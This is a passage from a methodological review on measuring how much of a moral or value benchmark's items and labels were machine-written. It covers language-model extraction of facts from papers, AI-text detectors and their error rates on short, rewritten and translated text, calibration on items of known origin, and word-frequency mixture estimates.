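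Most of these gaps lead reviewers to miss machine content, so a careful reading of papers tends to give a minimum. Coders can also see machine authorship where there is none, though, especially if they take "hybrid" or "synthetic" to mean that a language model was involved. Reading is also slow (Bean and colleagues needed 29 expert reviewers for 445 papers), so other teams have tried using language models to extract the information. Some of what papers omit is available from their authors. Röttger and colleagues contacted the creators of every dataset that had no licence, and at least five added one, but the team doesn't report asking who wrote the items.

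## Using language models to read thousands of papers

Several teams have used language models to fill in the codebook, but apparently none has focused only on value benchmarks. Their projects cover language-processing papers or dataset papers of every kind, and most collect information about the people who label data or judge a model's output, not about machine authorship. They do measure how accurately a model extracts such facts, which an auditor needs to know before relying on one.

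### How an extraction pipeline works

Researchers start with a large collection of papers and narrow it by searching for keywords or by asking a model whether each paper is relevant, as Bean and colleagues did. They convert the remaining PDFs to plain text and give each one to a model, along with a questionnaire that lists the permitted answers. People answer the same questions for a small sample of papers, the reference set, and the researchers compare these answers with the model's, field by field.

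Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used this method to study how researchers evaluate generated text. They asked three models four yes-or-no questions about each of 14,171 papers, including whether the paper used a language model as a judge. They took the majority answer, then had a fourth model check the answers for papers on text generation. To create a reference set, two people coded each of 110 papers and a third settled disagreements. The pipeline matched the human answer on the use of model judges for 95 percent of these papers, but matched it on whether the paper was about text generation for only 77 percent.

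Converting PDFs to text can lose information before the model sees it. In a separate check of 90 papers, people found an average of 13.9 results per paper that compared model judges with human judges, while the pipeline found 4.3. Yang and colleagues traced the gap to tables, most of which were lost in the conversion. A benchmark paper that lists the source of each subset only in a table would cause the same problem.

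Language models can also help build dataset catalogues. *MOLE* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) uses them to extract from papers the kind of details that an earlier catalogue of Arabic datasets had collected largely by hand.

### What papers report about annotators

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how well researchers document their annotators. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 keywords, such as "crowdworker", "manual annotation" and "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidate papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then extracted 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 of them. A task is one annotation setup with its own instructions and data, so a paper in which crowd workers write scenarios and experts rate them contains two tasks.

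Twelve researchers coded the reference set by hand. They started with 61 other papers but kept only 41, containing 72 tasks. They dropped a paper if they couldn't agree on its number of tasks, or if it was complicated and at least two of them thought it had more than three tasks. The measured accuracy therefore applies to the clearer papers, and the model may well have done worse on the messier ones among the 1,603.

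The questionnaire has 26 fields. The table shows the share of tasks for which papers reported a fact in each period. For the reference set, it also shows how often two people gave the same answer and how often the model matched the answer people finally settled on.

| Fact about the annotation | Reported, 2018–2021 | Reported, 2022–2025 | Two people agreed | Model matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 87% | 92% | 66% | 59% |
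| Number of items | 88% | 85% | 49% | 58% |
| Number of annotators | 49% | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Annotators per item | 69% | 63% | 68% | 69% |
| Payment | 37% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| Education | 22% | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| Full guidelines | 20% | 40% | 66% | 72% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% | 77% | 84% |
| Training | 13% | 21% | 83% | 88% |
| Age | 1% | 7% | 99% | 97% |

Papers usually report the source of the annotators and the amount of material, but seldom whether anyone trained the annotators or how well they knew the language. Papers now report most such details more often. The share of tasks done by crowd workers fell from 47 percent in the earlier period to 25 percent in the later one, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students and experts, rose from 32 to 53 percent. Overall reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the field introduced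 a checklist for responsible research. The checklist may only have formalised habits that were already spreading.

Value benchmarks would mostly fall under what Kunilovskaya and colleagues call subjective language and social meaning, a category that includes bias, stance and hate speech. Papers in this category rely more on crowd workers than other papers do, but overall they don't document their annotators any better, even though an annotator's background can affect a moral judgement more than it affects noun tagging.

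The accuracy figures are discouraging for an audit of machine content. The model correctly identified who the annotators were, the field closest to "who made the labels", in only 59 percent of tasks. Calculating the share of machine-written items requires the number of items, which the model got right 58 percent of the time and on which two people agreed even less often. Papers often give several totals, such as the items collected, filtered and annotated, and it isn't always obvious which one to use.

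Across all fields, the model matched the final human answers 79.9 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 79.2 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, because the final answers came out of discussion and should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. The model agreed with individual coders' original answers 74.8 percent of the time, which is still close to human performance on a task that people find hard.

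Researchers can't estimate the machine-written share from the 1,603 papers, even by recoding them carefully. Nearly all the keywords describe human work, so a paper about a fully synthetic benchmark would often match none of them. The instructions also tell the model to ignore anything that did not involve human annotators, and there is no field for machine labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers who use language models as annotators report the exact model, the prompts and the checks, which would make a later audit much easier.

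### How accurate is accurate enough

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) set a minimum accuracy that a model had to reach on each field before they used its answers. They studied how researchers report human evaluation of long generated texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogues. They used keywords and a vote among three models to select 1,891 of 9,172 conference papers published between 2023 and 2025. They then sampled 356 of the selected papers to code by hand and found that 72, or 20 percent, did not belong in the study.

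Their codebook has 37 questions, 20 of which cover facts readers would need to repeat the evaluation. The coders gave credit for any information at all. In a test of agreement on five papers, a very small sample, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers to 81 percent of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51), 69 percent of multiple-choice questions with one answer, and 53 percent of those with several.

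Half of the 284 remaining papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 facts, and none reported all of them. The number of annotators was missing from 23 percent and the number of judged samples from 15 percent. Only 52 percent included the guidelines, 46 percent a measure of agreement, 29 percent any information about payment and 11 percent an ethics review. A recruitment platform was not named in 65 percent. This is compatible with the finding that 90 percent of annotation tasks come with information about who the annotators were, because a paper that mentions "three graduate students" describes its annotators without naming a platform. Small differences in a codebook can therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same literature.

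Mei and colleagues then had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, answer the questions, and compared its answers with people's on 125 papers. They decided to report the model's answers only for fields where its accuracy was above 0.75. Of the 31 fields they tested, 13 passed. The field closest to machine labels, whether a paper's researchers had used language models to evaluate outputs, failed with an accuracy of 0.72.

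A model can pass without being able to find the information. No paper in the hand-coded set used a power analysis (a calculation of how large a sample needs to be), so a program that always answered "no" would match the model's perfect score. Only 6 percent of papers reported filtering out bad annotations, so the same program would score about 94 percent on that field, while the model scored 90. The model also did no better than the program on ethics review and on restrictions on who could take part. It did do better on whether a paper reported agreement, scoring 78 percent when the program would score only 54. An auditor should therefore compare the model's accuracy with the score for always giving the most common answer. This comparison matters most for fully synthetic benchmarks, which were rare in the reviews of 2024 and earlier.

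### Scoring where the data came from

DataRubrics is the only one of these codebooks that has a direct question about whether people or machines made a dataset. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* as a way for reviewers and authors to assess dataset papers. They object that existing checklists describe a dataset but give no standard for judging it. Their scheme covers ten aspects: the sources of the data, its annotators, novelty, creation, use, annotation guidelines, quality checks, human languages, other languages such as chemical notation, and code. Coders can select several origins for one dataset, and must justify each choice and cite the part of the paper that supports it.

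For each kind of data, the source field allows "human generated", "model generated" and "unknown origin". A separate field records who annotated the data, with "AI model" as an option. These two fields are close to the division between items and labels that a value audit needs. However, "model generated" includes simulations and other data-generating programs, so templates could cause the same confusion here as under Röttger's "hybrid" code.

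Winata and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to classify up to 100 papers a year from each of several groups of conferences on machine learning, language, vision and speech. Their charts show that the share of papers introducing model-generated data rose consistently at every venue from 2022 to 2024, but the text gives no counts or percentages for human-made and model-generated datasets. The rise is better evidence of a trend than the 15 recent value datasets in Röttger's catalogue could provide, but it covers image and sound datasets too and is weak evidence about moral scenarios.

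### One sentence, several codes

Suppose the methods section of a benchmark paper contains the sentence "The 2,000 scenarios were annotated using GPT-4 and verified." This could describe at least four different procedures, because it leaves out who did the verifying, how much of the data they checked, and whether they could change anything.

| What may have happened | Who made the labels | Labels checked by people |
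|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labelled everything and people reviewed every label | GPT-4, or arguably the reviewers if they could overrule it | 100% |
| GPT-4 labelled everything and people reviewed 100 labels | GPT-4 | 5% |
| GPT-4 labelled everything and a second model reviewed it | GPT-4 | 0% |
| People chose every label after seeing GPT-4's suggestion | People, with machine help | 100% |

The existing codebooks would treat the sentence differently. Under the rules of Kunilovskaya and colleagues, a model that took "verified" to mean human checking would record an annotation task by unnamed people, while one that did not would skip the paper. DataRubrics would probably list an AI model as the annotator, but its quality-check field would depend on a guess about the verifier. If the guess was "people", they would count as non-experts, which is the DataRubrics default when a paper doesn't describe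 its annotators.

The sentence also leaves open who wrote the scenarios. A hurried coder, human or machine, could easily mark them as machine-written because GPT-4 appears in the same sentence. It is most defensible to code the labels as machine-made, the check as unspecified and the author of the scenarios as unknown.

### Silence is not a "no"

When a paper doesn't mention who or what wrote its items, coders tend to class them as human-written, as they would if the paper stated "Two of the authors wrote all the scenarios". A questionnaire's rules can also merge these two cases. Mei and colleagues use a single answer, "No or N/A", whether a paper rules something out or never mentions it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tell the model to answer "No" about training whenever a paper doesn't mention it. This is reasonable for a study of reporting, and they warn that missing information doesn't show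 that a practice was absent, but the same default would not suit a field that records whether items are machine-written.

An analysis can also mistakenly count missing information as reported. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5 percent of tasks. That figure includes 1,061 tasks, or 40 percent of the total, that the model classed as needing no special knowledge, whether or not the paper described the annotators. If those tasks are not counted as reported, the share falls to 47 percent of all tasks. Their detailed results also list a value for agreement between annotators in nearly every task, although 1,605 of the 2,667 tasks have no agreement measure. They probably counted the words "not reported" as a value.

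A better field for item authorship would have four answers: people, a language model, both, and not stated. The coder would have to quote the passage that supports any of the first three. Keeping papers that don't state who wrote the items separate also lets the auditor calculate how much they could change the final share.

### Which way the errors lean

Reading more papers reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct for errors that lean one way. In the reference set of Yang and colleagues, the pipeline's errors leaned heavily towards "yes". It missed almost no true cases, with recall between 0.96 and 1.0 on the four questions, but its precision was only 0.72 to 0.84. For model judges, the published rates imply that it flagged 31 of the 110 papers when 26 had used them, or 28 percent instead of 24. Yang and colleagues designed the pipeline to avoid missing relevant papers, and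 they later removed some false positives by excluding certain topics.

Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 human codings of conference papers with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's answers. They judged 26 percent of the codings to be wrong, even though a second expert had already reviewed them. In a substantial portion of the errors, coders had recorded human-written annotations as model-generated, and the model's own codings showed a similar pattern. Because the model's answers guided the recheck, the researchers may have missed mistakes that the model shared with the human coders, so the true error rate could be higher.

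Coders seem especially likely to mistake a model being tested for one used to build the dataset when they read value benchmark papers, because these papers constantly mention GPT-4 and similar systems as test subjects. If newer papers mention more models, this error could also exaggerate growth in the share of machine-written items and labels.

Other features of a pipeline lower the count. The model misses information in lost tables, and Mei and colleagues told theirs to answer "NA" or "No or N/A" when unsure. They report only overall accuracy for each field, which doesn't show the direction of the model's errors. An auditor can't assume that a model overcounts or undercounts machine content, and should measure its sensitivity and specificity on papers about value benchmarks, separately for items and labels.

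The literature on value benchmarks is small enough that full automation is unnecessary. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that hand coding cost €6,300 in staff time, or about €100 for each of the 61 papers, while the model cost €8,300, or about €4 for each candidate. At their rate for hand coding, all 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues would cost about €7,000 to code. A model would be more useful for searching widely and collecting every passage about where the items and labels came from, with people deciding what each passage means.

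## Running detectors on benchmark items

If a paper doesn't state who wrote its items, an auditor can run them through a detector, a program that judges whether a language model wrote a text. Nobody appears to have published detector results for a moral, value or safety benchmark, so the error rates here come from other kinds of text, such as reviews, news articles and research abstracts. Most of these texts are far longer than a moral scenario.

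A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, or 100 percent minus specificity. Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

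### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 20 options. Language models favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine authorship. But conventional human prose is predictable too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers of English wrote between 2018 and 2022. The four detectors that use simple measures of predictability flagged at least 99.8 percent of them. (Researchers had reported a bias against non-native writers as early as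 2023.)

DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text with *k* slightly reworded versions of itself. A model tends to pick wording close to the most probable it could have found, so small changes usually make machine text less likely. They affect human text less consistently. The score is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j),$$

where the second term averages over the reworded versions, and a high score points to a machine.

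Binoculars, from 2024, adjusts for unusual content, which makes a text hard to predict whoever wrote it. A scenario about a beekeeper who hides a stowaway is one example. Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity under one language model by the average cross-entropy between that model's predictions and a second model's predictions for the same text. A low ratio means that the wording is about as predictable as a model's own would be at that point in the story. In the test by Park and colleagues, Binoculars flagged at most 0.1 percent of the manuscripts, while Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, flagged at least 25 percent.

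To build a classifier, developers collect human texts, have language models write others, and train a neural network to tell them apart. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. A third, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A classifier can pick up cues that no formula captures, but it learns them from particular generators and kinds of writing and may fail on others.

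A watermark check looks for a signal that someone deliberately put into the text. In one common scheme, the generator's software uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and then favours green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of *n* tokens should contain about *n*/2 green ones by chance. Anyone with the key can count the actual number, *g*, and calculate

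$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

With a strict threshold of *z* = 4, a text of 50 tokens needs 40 green tokens, a text of 20 needs 19, and a text of fewer than 16 can never reach the threshold. An auditor also needs the cooperation of whoever holds the key. Dataset builders could provide that cooperation. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) used Llama 3 to rephrase the questions of existing benchmarks with a secret watermark, to make it possible to tell later whether a model had trained on them. An auditor could use the same key to confirm that a machine had worded the questions.

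### Error rates on longer texts

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news and novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. In July 2026 Epoch AI published a similar test with newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and passages of about 500 words. The models either wrote from a short prompt alone or imitated a particular author's style after seeing five of that author's passages.

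| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | Machine text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | Plain machine text missed, 2026 | Imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The 2025 figures use a score threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four generators. An older open classifier in the same study, based on RoBERTa, flagged 95 percent of the human passages as machine-written at that threshold, so it is useless for an audit.

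The imitation condition matters most for value benchmarks because their builders often give the generator handwritten examples, as they did for AMAeval and half of MoralChoice. The detectors missed 1 to 5 percent of machine-written imitations of fiction and 24 to 29 percent of imitations of scientific writing. Moral scenarios are closer to fiction than to scientific writing, but nobody has tested whether detectors miss them at the lower rate.

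Detectors have had mixed results on RAID, a large public test set that covers many generators and kinds of text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts from RAID or on 200 texts by newer models. A perfect score on 200 texts is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5 percent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used RAID's machine-written texts, which come largely from models of around 2023. Binoculars and an open version of Pangram each caught only about 72 percent of them. The commercial Pangram 4 caught about 87 percent, judging by the published overlap between its misses and those of the open version.

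Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a check on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had classed as machine-written. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the 500 articles Pangram had classed as human, but it also classed 108 of the other 500 as human. An auditor of this sample would report a machine-written share of 50 percent with Pangram and 40 percent with GPTZero.

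People who know machine text well can detect it too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found that a majority vote of five such people misjudged one of 300 articles. Ordinary readers do far worse. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), survey participants recognised 43 percent of posts that a model had altered and 67 percent of human ones, which is little better than guessing. A panel of experienced readers might be a useful check on a few hundred long items, but the result for whole articles is weak evidence of how well a panel would judge two-sentence dilemmas.

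### Short items

Researchers often leave out short texts when they test detectors. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), for example, drops human documents of fewer than 200 words from most of its datasets. Galatolo and colleagues capped the scenarios in AMAeval at 100 words, and a scenario of one to three sentences may have 20 to 60 words.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested detectors at these lengths (100 tokens is about 75 words). They used human text from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, and machine text from two small open models. For the two middle columns of the table, they set a separate threshold for each length, chosen to flag about 5 percent of human texts. For the last column, they set one threshold on 200-token texts and used it at every length.

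| Tokens | Machine text caught by Binoculars | Machine text caught by log-likelihood | Human text flagged by Binoculars, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4% | 29% |
| 20 | 13% | 5% | 24% |
| 50 | 22% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 36% | 7% |

These scores average evidence over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. If a threshold gives a false positive rate of α at length *n*₀, and the average human score doesn't change with length, the rate at length *n* is

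$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. A threshold with a 1 percent false positive rate at 200 tokens therefore flags 12 percent of human texts at 50 tokens. For log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of a text's probability averaged over its tokens, the human average falls as texts get shorter. A fixed threshold then flags fewer human texts but also misses more machine ones.

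A separate threshold for each text length fixes the false positives, but short texts still give the detector less evidence. Janga and Zhan derive a formula in which the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between human and machine scores per token, so half the gap requires four times the text. They estimate that a log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 percent of machine texts at a 5 percent false positive rate.

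Commercial classifiers seem to do much better. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, about 160 from people and 160 from each model. Their rates imply that Pangram missed 11 of about 656 machine passages (2 percent) and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human ones, while GPTZero missed 62 (9 percent) and wrongly flagged 2 percent. An auditor would probably get worse results, because the researchers chose most of their thresholds to suit the same passages they tested, which an auditor can't do without knowing who wrote each one. Also, one of the four short machine texts they print as examples is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to make a joke about people with dwarfism, which any detector should recognise and any benchmark builder would delete.

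Artefacts of generation also affect other tests. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports results for classifiers trained on texts of a given length from a test set called DetectRL. The classifiers ranked a machine text above a human one about 85 percent of the time at 25 characters, and 91 to 97 percent of the time at 100 characters. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) reports that DetectRL contains artefacts of generation that affect its results. An opening such as "Sure! Here's" would make even a very short text easy to classify.

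Training or calibrating on short text helps. For Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 27 percent of 50-word human passages as machine-written at its default threshold. With a threshold set on human text of the same length, it flagged 1.5 percent and still caught 79 percent of machine passages. An auditor can also make items longer by submitting the scenario with its answer options, if the same person or model probably wrote both.

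### Rewritten, polished and translated items

Many moral items combine human content with machine-written text. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) takes dilemmas that people posted online and has GPT-4o rewrite each as a first-person story of about 200 words. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses GPT-4o to convert Reddit posts into short dilemmas, modeled on five examples from another dataset.

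The closest test of this kind of rewriting used scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions reduce each of 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 to its key points, then write a new abstract from them. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. In a sample of 400 rewrites per model, it missed 6.5 percent of those by GPT-5 but 80 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. A detector with almost perfect specificity can therefore still give a machine-written share that is several times too low.

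Lightly edited text is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about whether it counts as machine-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 percent of abstracts from 2013–15 after a model had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. Neither flagged any of the originals. If the audit counts any use of a model, Pangram missed 36 percent of the edited abstracts and GPTZero missed 62 percent. If it counts only text that a model generated, most of the flags are false positives.

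Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, collected texts that people and models wrote together, with a record of every edit, and found that detectors often work well for only some meanings of "AI-generated". Models had typically produced about three-quarters of the tokens in the collection's co-written texts. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram flagged 94 percent of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Some products return a "mixed" verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting mixed verdicts as machine-written and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate on old essays about tenfold. The auditor should decide how to treat polished items and mixed verdicts before seeing any results.

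These studies don't measure how well detectors recognise machine translation, which produced almost all of MultiTP, but they suggest that languages other than English are difficult for detectors. On non-English machine text, Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 15 percent for Binoculars, 36 percent for the open version of Pangram and 71 percent for Pangram 4. Translation may be harder still, because a person chose the content and the structure of each sentence. For translated items, an auditor would do better to rely on the dataset's documentation than on a detector.

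Human filtering could also affect sensitivity. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios when they built MoralChoice. If the repetitive drafts were also the easiest to detect, a detector would catch a smaller share of the published items than of the raw output. It's therefore best to measure sensitivity on published datasets, which have already been filtered.

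### Old and new generators

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test how well each worked on models outside its training data. A detector trained on a given model version caught almost all of that version's rewrites. One trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85 percent, but it caught only 27 percent of GPT-5's rewrites and 4 percent of Muse-Glimmer's. Accuracy dropped sharply with these two models rather than declining steadily over time, and the drops coincided with large changes in vocabulary.

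Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. Language models from 2022 to 2024 wrote most of the known machine-written moral items, so a detector that works well on this year's models may miss them. Commercial products probably train on many generations at once, but a single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors and accepting a flag from any of them caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged 12 percent of human abstracts, compared with about 1 percent for each detector alone.

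### Calibrating on items of known origin

None of these error rates comes from moral items, so an auditor has to measure them on such items. Items published before capable text generators existed, such as the short and long scenarios in ETHICS, can serve as known human text. Known machine text can come from datasets with a disclosed generator, such as MoralChoice, Right vs. Right, AMAeval and *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a set of everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote. Galatolo and colleagues give the exact versions of the two models they used for AMAeval.

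The auditor first sorts the items by length and puts some of the human ones in each length group aside as a reference set. For a new item *x* with score *s*(*x*), where a higher score is more machine-like, Janga and Zhan calculate

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference items scoring at least } s(x)}{m + 1},$$

where *m* is the number of human reference items in that length group. Flagging items with *p* of 0.05 or less gives a false positive rate of at most 5 percent on average, if the new human items resemble the reference items. A 1 percent rate requires at least 99 reference items in every group, and ETHICS has plenty. The auditor then runs the detector on the known machine items and records its sensitivity separately for each length and generator. If sensitivity is too low in a length group, Janga and Zhan advise giving no verdict for that group. In their own data, a minimum sensitivity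 of 50 percent ruled out everything except Binoculars at 200 tokens.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 items of about 50 tokens each, of which 200 are machine-written. At the rates in the table above (a sensitivity of 22 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent), Binoculars would flag about 84 items, and only 44 of them would be machine-written. If none of the items were machine-written, it would still flag 50. The auditor could correct the total for known errors, but a small mistake in the false positive rate would change the corrected total a great deal. If Pangram performed as well on moral items as on the short passages in the Chicago study, it would flag about 205 items, nearly all correctly. At the prices in that study, checking 100,000 short items with Pangram would cost about $160, so cost is no reason to skip the calibration.

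### Where calibration can mislead

The detector may have been trained on the calibration data. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram seemed to catch 90 percent of fully machine-written English texts, but only 73 percent once they left out a test set that came from the same collection as its training data. Using the higher figure would have made their estimate of machine-written web pages about 20 percent too low. ETHICS, MoralChoice and similar datasets are public, and developers of commercial detectors don't normally disclose all their training data. An auditor can reduce this risk by having named models write new scenarios on the same topics and at the same length as older human-written ones.

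Detectors based on predictability may also mistake human text for machine text if their underlying models trained on it. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that, under idealised conditions, the same score is best for detecting machine text and for detecting whether a model trained on a text. That score is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability in human writing. In their experiments, Binoculars, a machine-text detector, was also the best method for detecting training data. If a detector's models trained on ETHICS, its items may therefore look machine-written. An auditor using ETHICS as the human reference would then set the threshold too high and miss machine items elsewhere. Unpublished human scenarios from before 2022 would be a better reference, if any are available.

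Human and machine calibration items can also differ in topic, period and format. If all the human items are in the first person and all the machine items are in the second, a detector may appear to work only because the pronouns differ. A detector can also flag some kinds of human text more often than others. A threshold that Janga and Zhan set on mixed sources flagged 13 percent of human-written 50-token Wikipedia passages but under 1 percent of human-written news passages. Visokay and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1 percent of human benchmark text and found that it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only web pages from before 2022.

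Templates are a particular problem for moral items. The generation prompt in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) requires two lines on the protagonist, three on the background, four on the conflict and one for the question. People also write benchmarks to fixed patterns, and a detector may flag the pattern itself. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A detector could likewise wrongly flag most of a templated human-written dataset, however large. The auditor should therefore calibrate on several human-written datasets with different formats and compare their false positive rates instead of pooling the items.

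A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found 5,278 that both Binoculars and the open version of Pangram flagged, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. The two detectors' misses on machine text overlapped moderately. Pangram 4 missed many of the same texts as the open version, so the researchers left it out of their estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For a value audit, it would be sensible to pair a commercial classifier with a predictability score such as Binoculars on long English items, but Binoculars adds little at 50 tokens.

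Commercial detectors also change. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired version 3.3.2, which both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno had tested. An auditor should run the calibration items and the unknown items through the same version within a few days and keep the raw scores.

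## Stylistic signatures across a whole dataset

A two-sentence scenario gives a detector little evidence for classifying it, but an auditor who only wants to know the machine-written share of a dataset doesn't need to classify each item. Suppose a word appears in 3 percent of human-written scenarios and 6 percent of machine-written ones. Finding the word in one scenario only doubles the odds that a machine wrote that scenario. But in a set of 2,000 scenarios, the word should appear in about 60 if humans wrote them all and about 120 if machines did, and chance would rarely push the human count above 80. This assumes that the items are independent. If 100 of them come from one template that includes the word, the count is much weaker evidence.

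A measurable writing habit is called a stylometric signature. It may involve favoured words, recurring names and settings, uniform length, low variety or repeated openings. Such habits can differ greatly between models. In *DetectRL*, the test set with leftover chatbot phrases, *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* counts 13,261 stock openings in the text by Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, and eight in the text by ChatGPT. Benchmark builders would delete most such phrases, so the habits that survive editing are more useful for an audit. Nobody seems to have published a signature analysis of a moral or value benchmark, and the figures here come from peer reviews, research abstracts and chatbot answers.

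### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences came from language models. They started with reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model review papers under the instructions that human reviewers receive. For each adjective *t*, they calculated *p*(*t*), the share of human sentences that contain it, and *q*(*t*), the share of machine sentences that do. Adjectives gave more stable results than other parts of speech. If words occur independently of each other, the probability of a sentence *x* in human text is

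$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr),$$

and *Q*(*x*), its probability in machine text, has the same form with *q* in place of *p*. The method treats the whole collection as a mixture, (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*, where α is the machine-written share. The estimate is the α that makes the *n* observed sentences most likely, which means that it maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\bigr).$$

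An invented example with one marker word shows how this works. Suppose that "torn" appears in 2 percent of human sentences about dilemmas and 10 percent of machine ones, and that 440 of a benchmark's 10,000 sentences contain it. The log-likelihood is −1,914 if α is 0, −1,805 if it is 0.3, −1,811 if it is 0.4 and −2,020 if it is 1. The maximum is at 0.3, where the mixture predicts exactly the observed rate *r* of 4.4 percent. With a single word, the solution is simply

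$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r - p}{q - p} = \frac{0.044 - 0.02}{0.10 - 0.02} = 0.30.$$

The sampling error is about five percentage points either way. With 500 sentences, which is closer to the size of a small value benchmark, it would be about 22 points. Using many words reduces this error, but it doesn't help if *p* is wrong. If people writing this sort of dilemma actually use "torn" in 3 percent of sentences, the true share is 20 percent.

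Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of known human and machine reviews and found errors of less than 2.4 percentage points in the estimated shares. A conventional classifier trained on the same texts estimated the shares less accurately. However, a classifier can be more accurate on individual texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) reports that a trained classifier classified 99.7 percent of texts correctly, compared with 93.2 percent for a word-mixture method. An auditor could reasonably use the mixture method to estimate the overall share and a classifier to find suspicious items.

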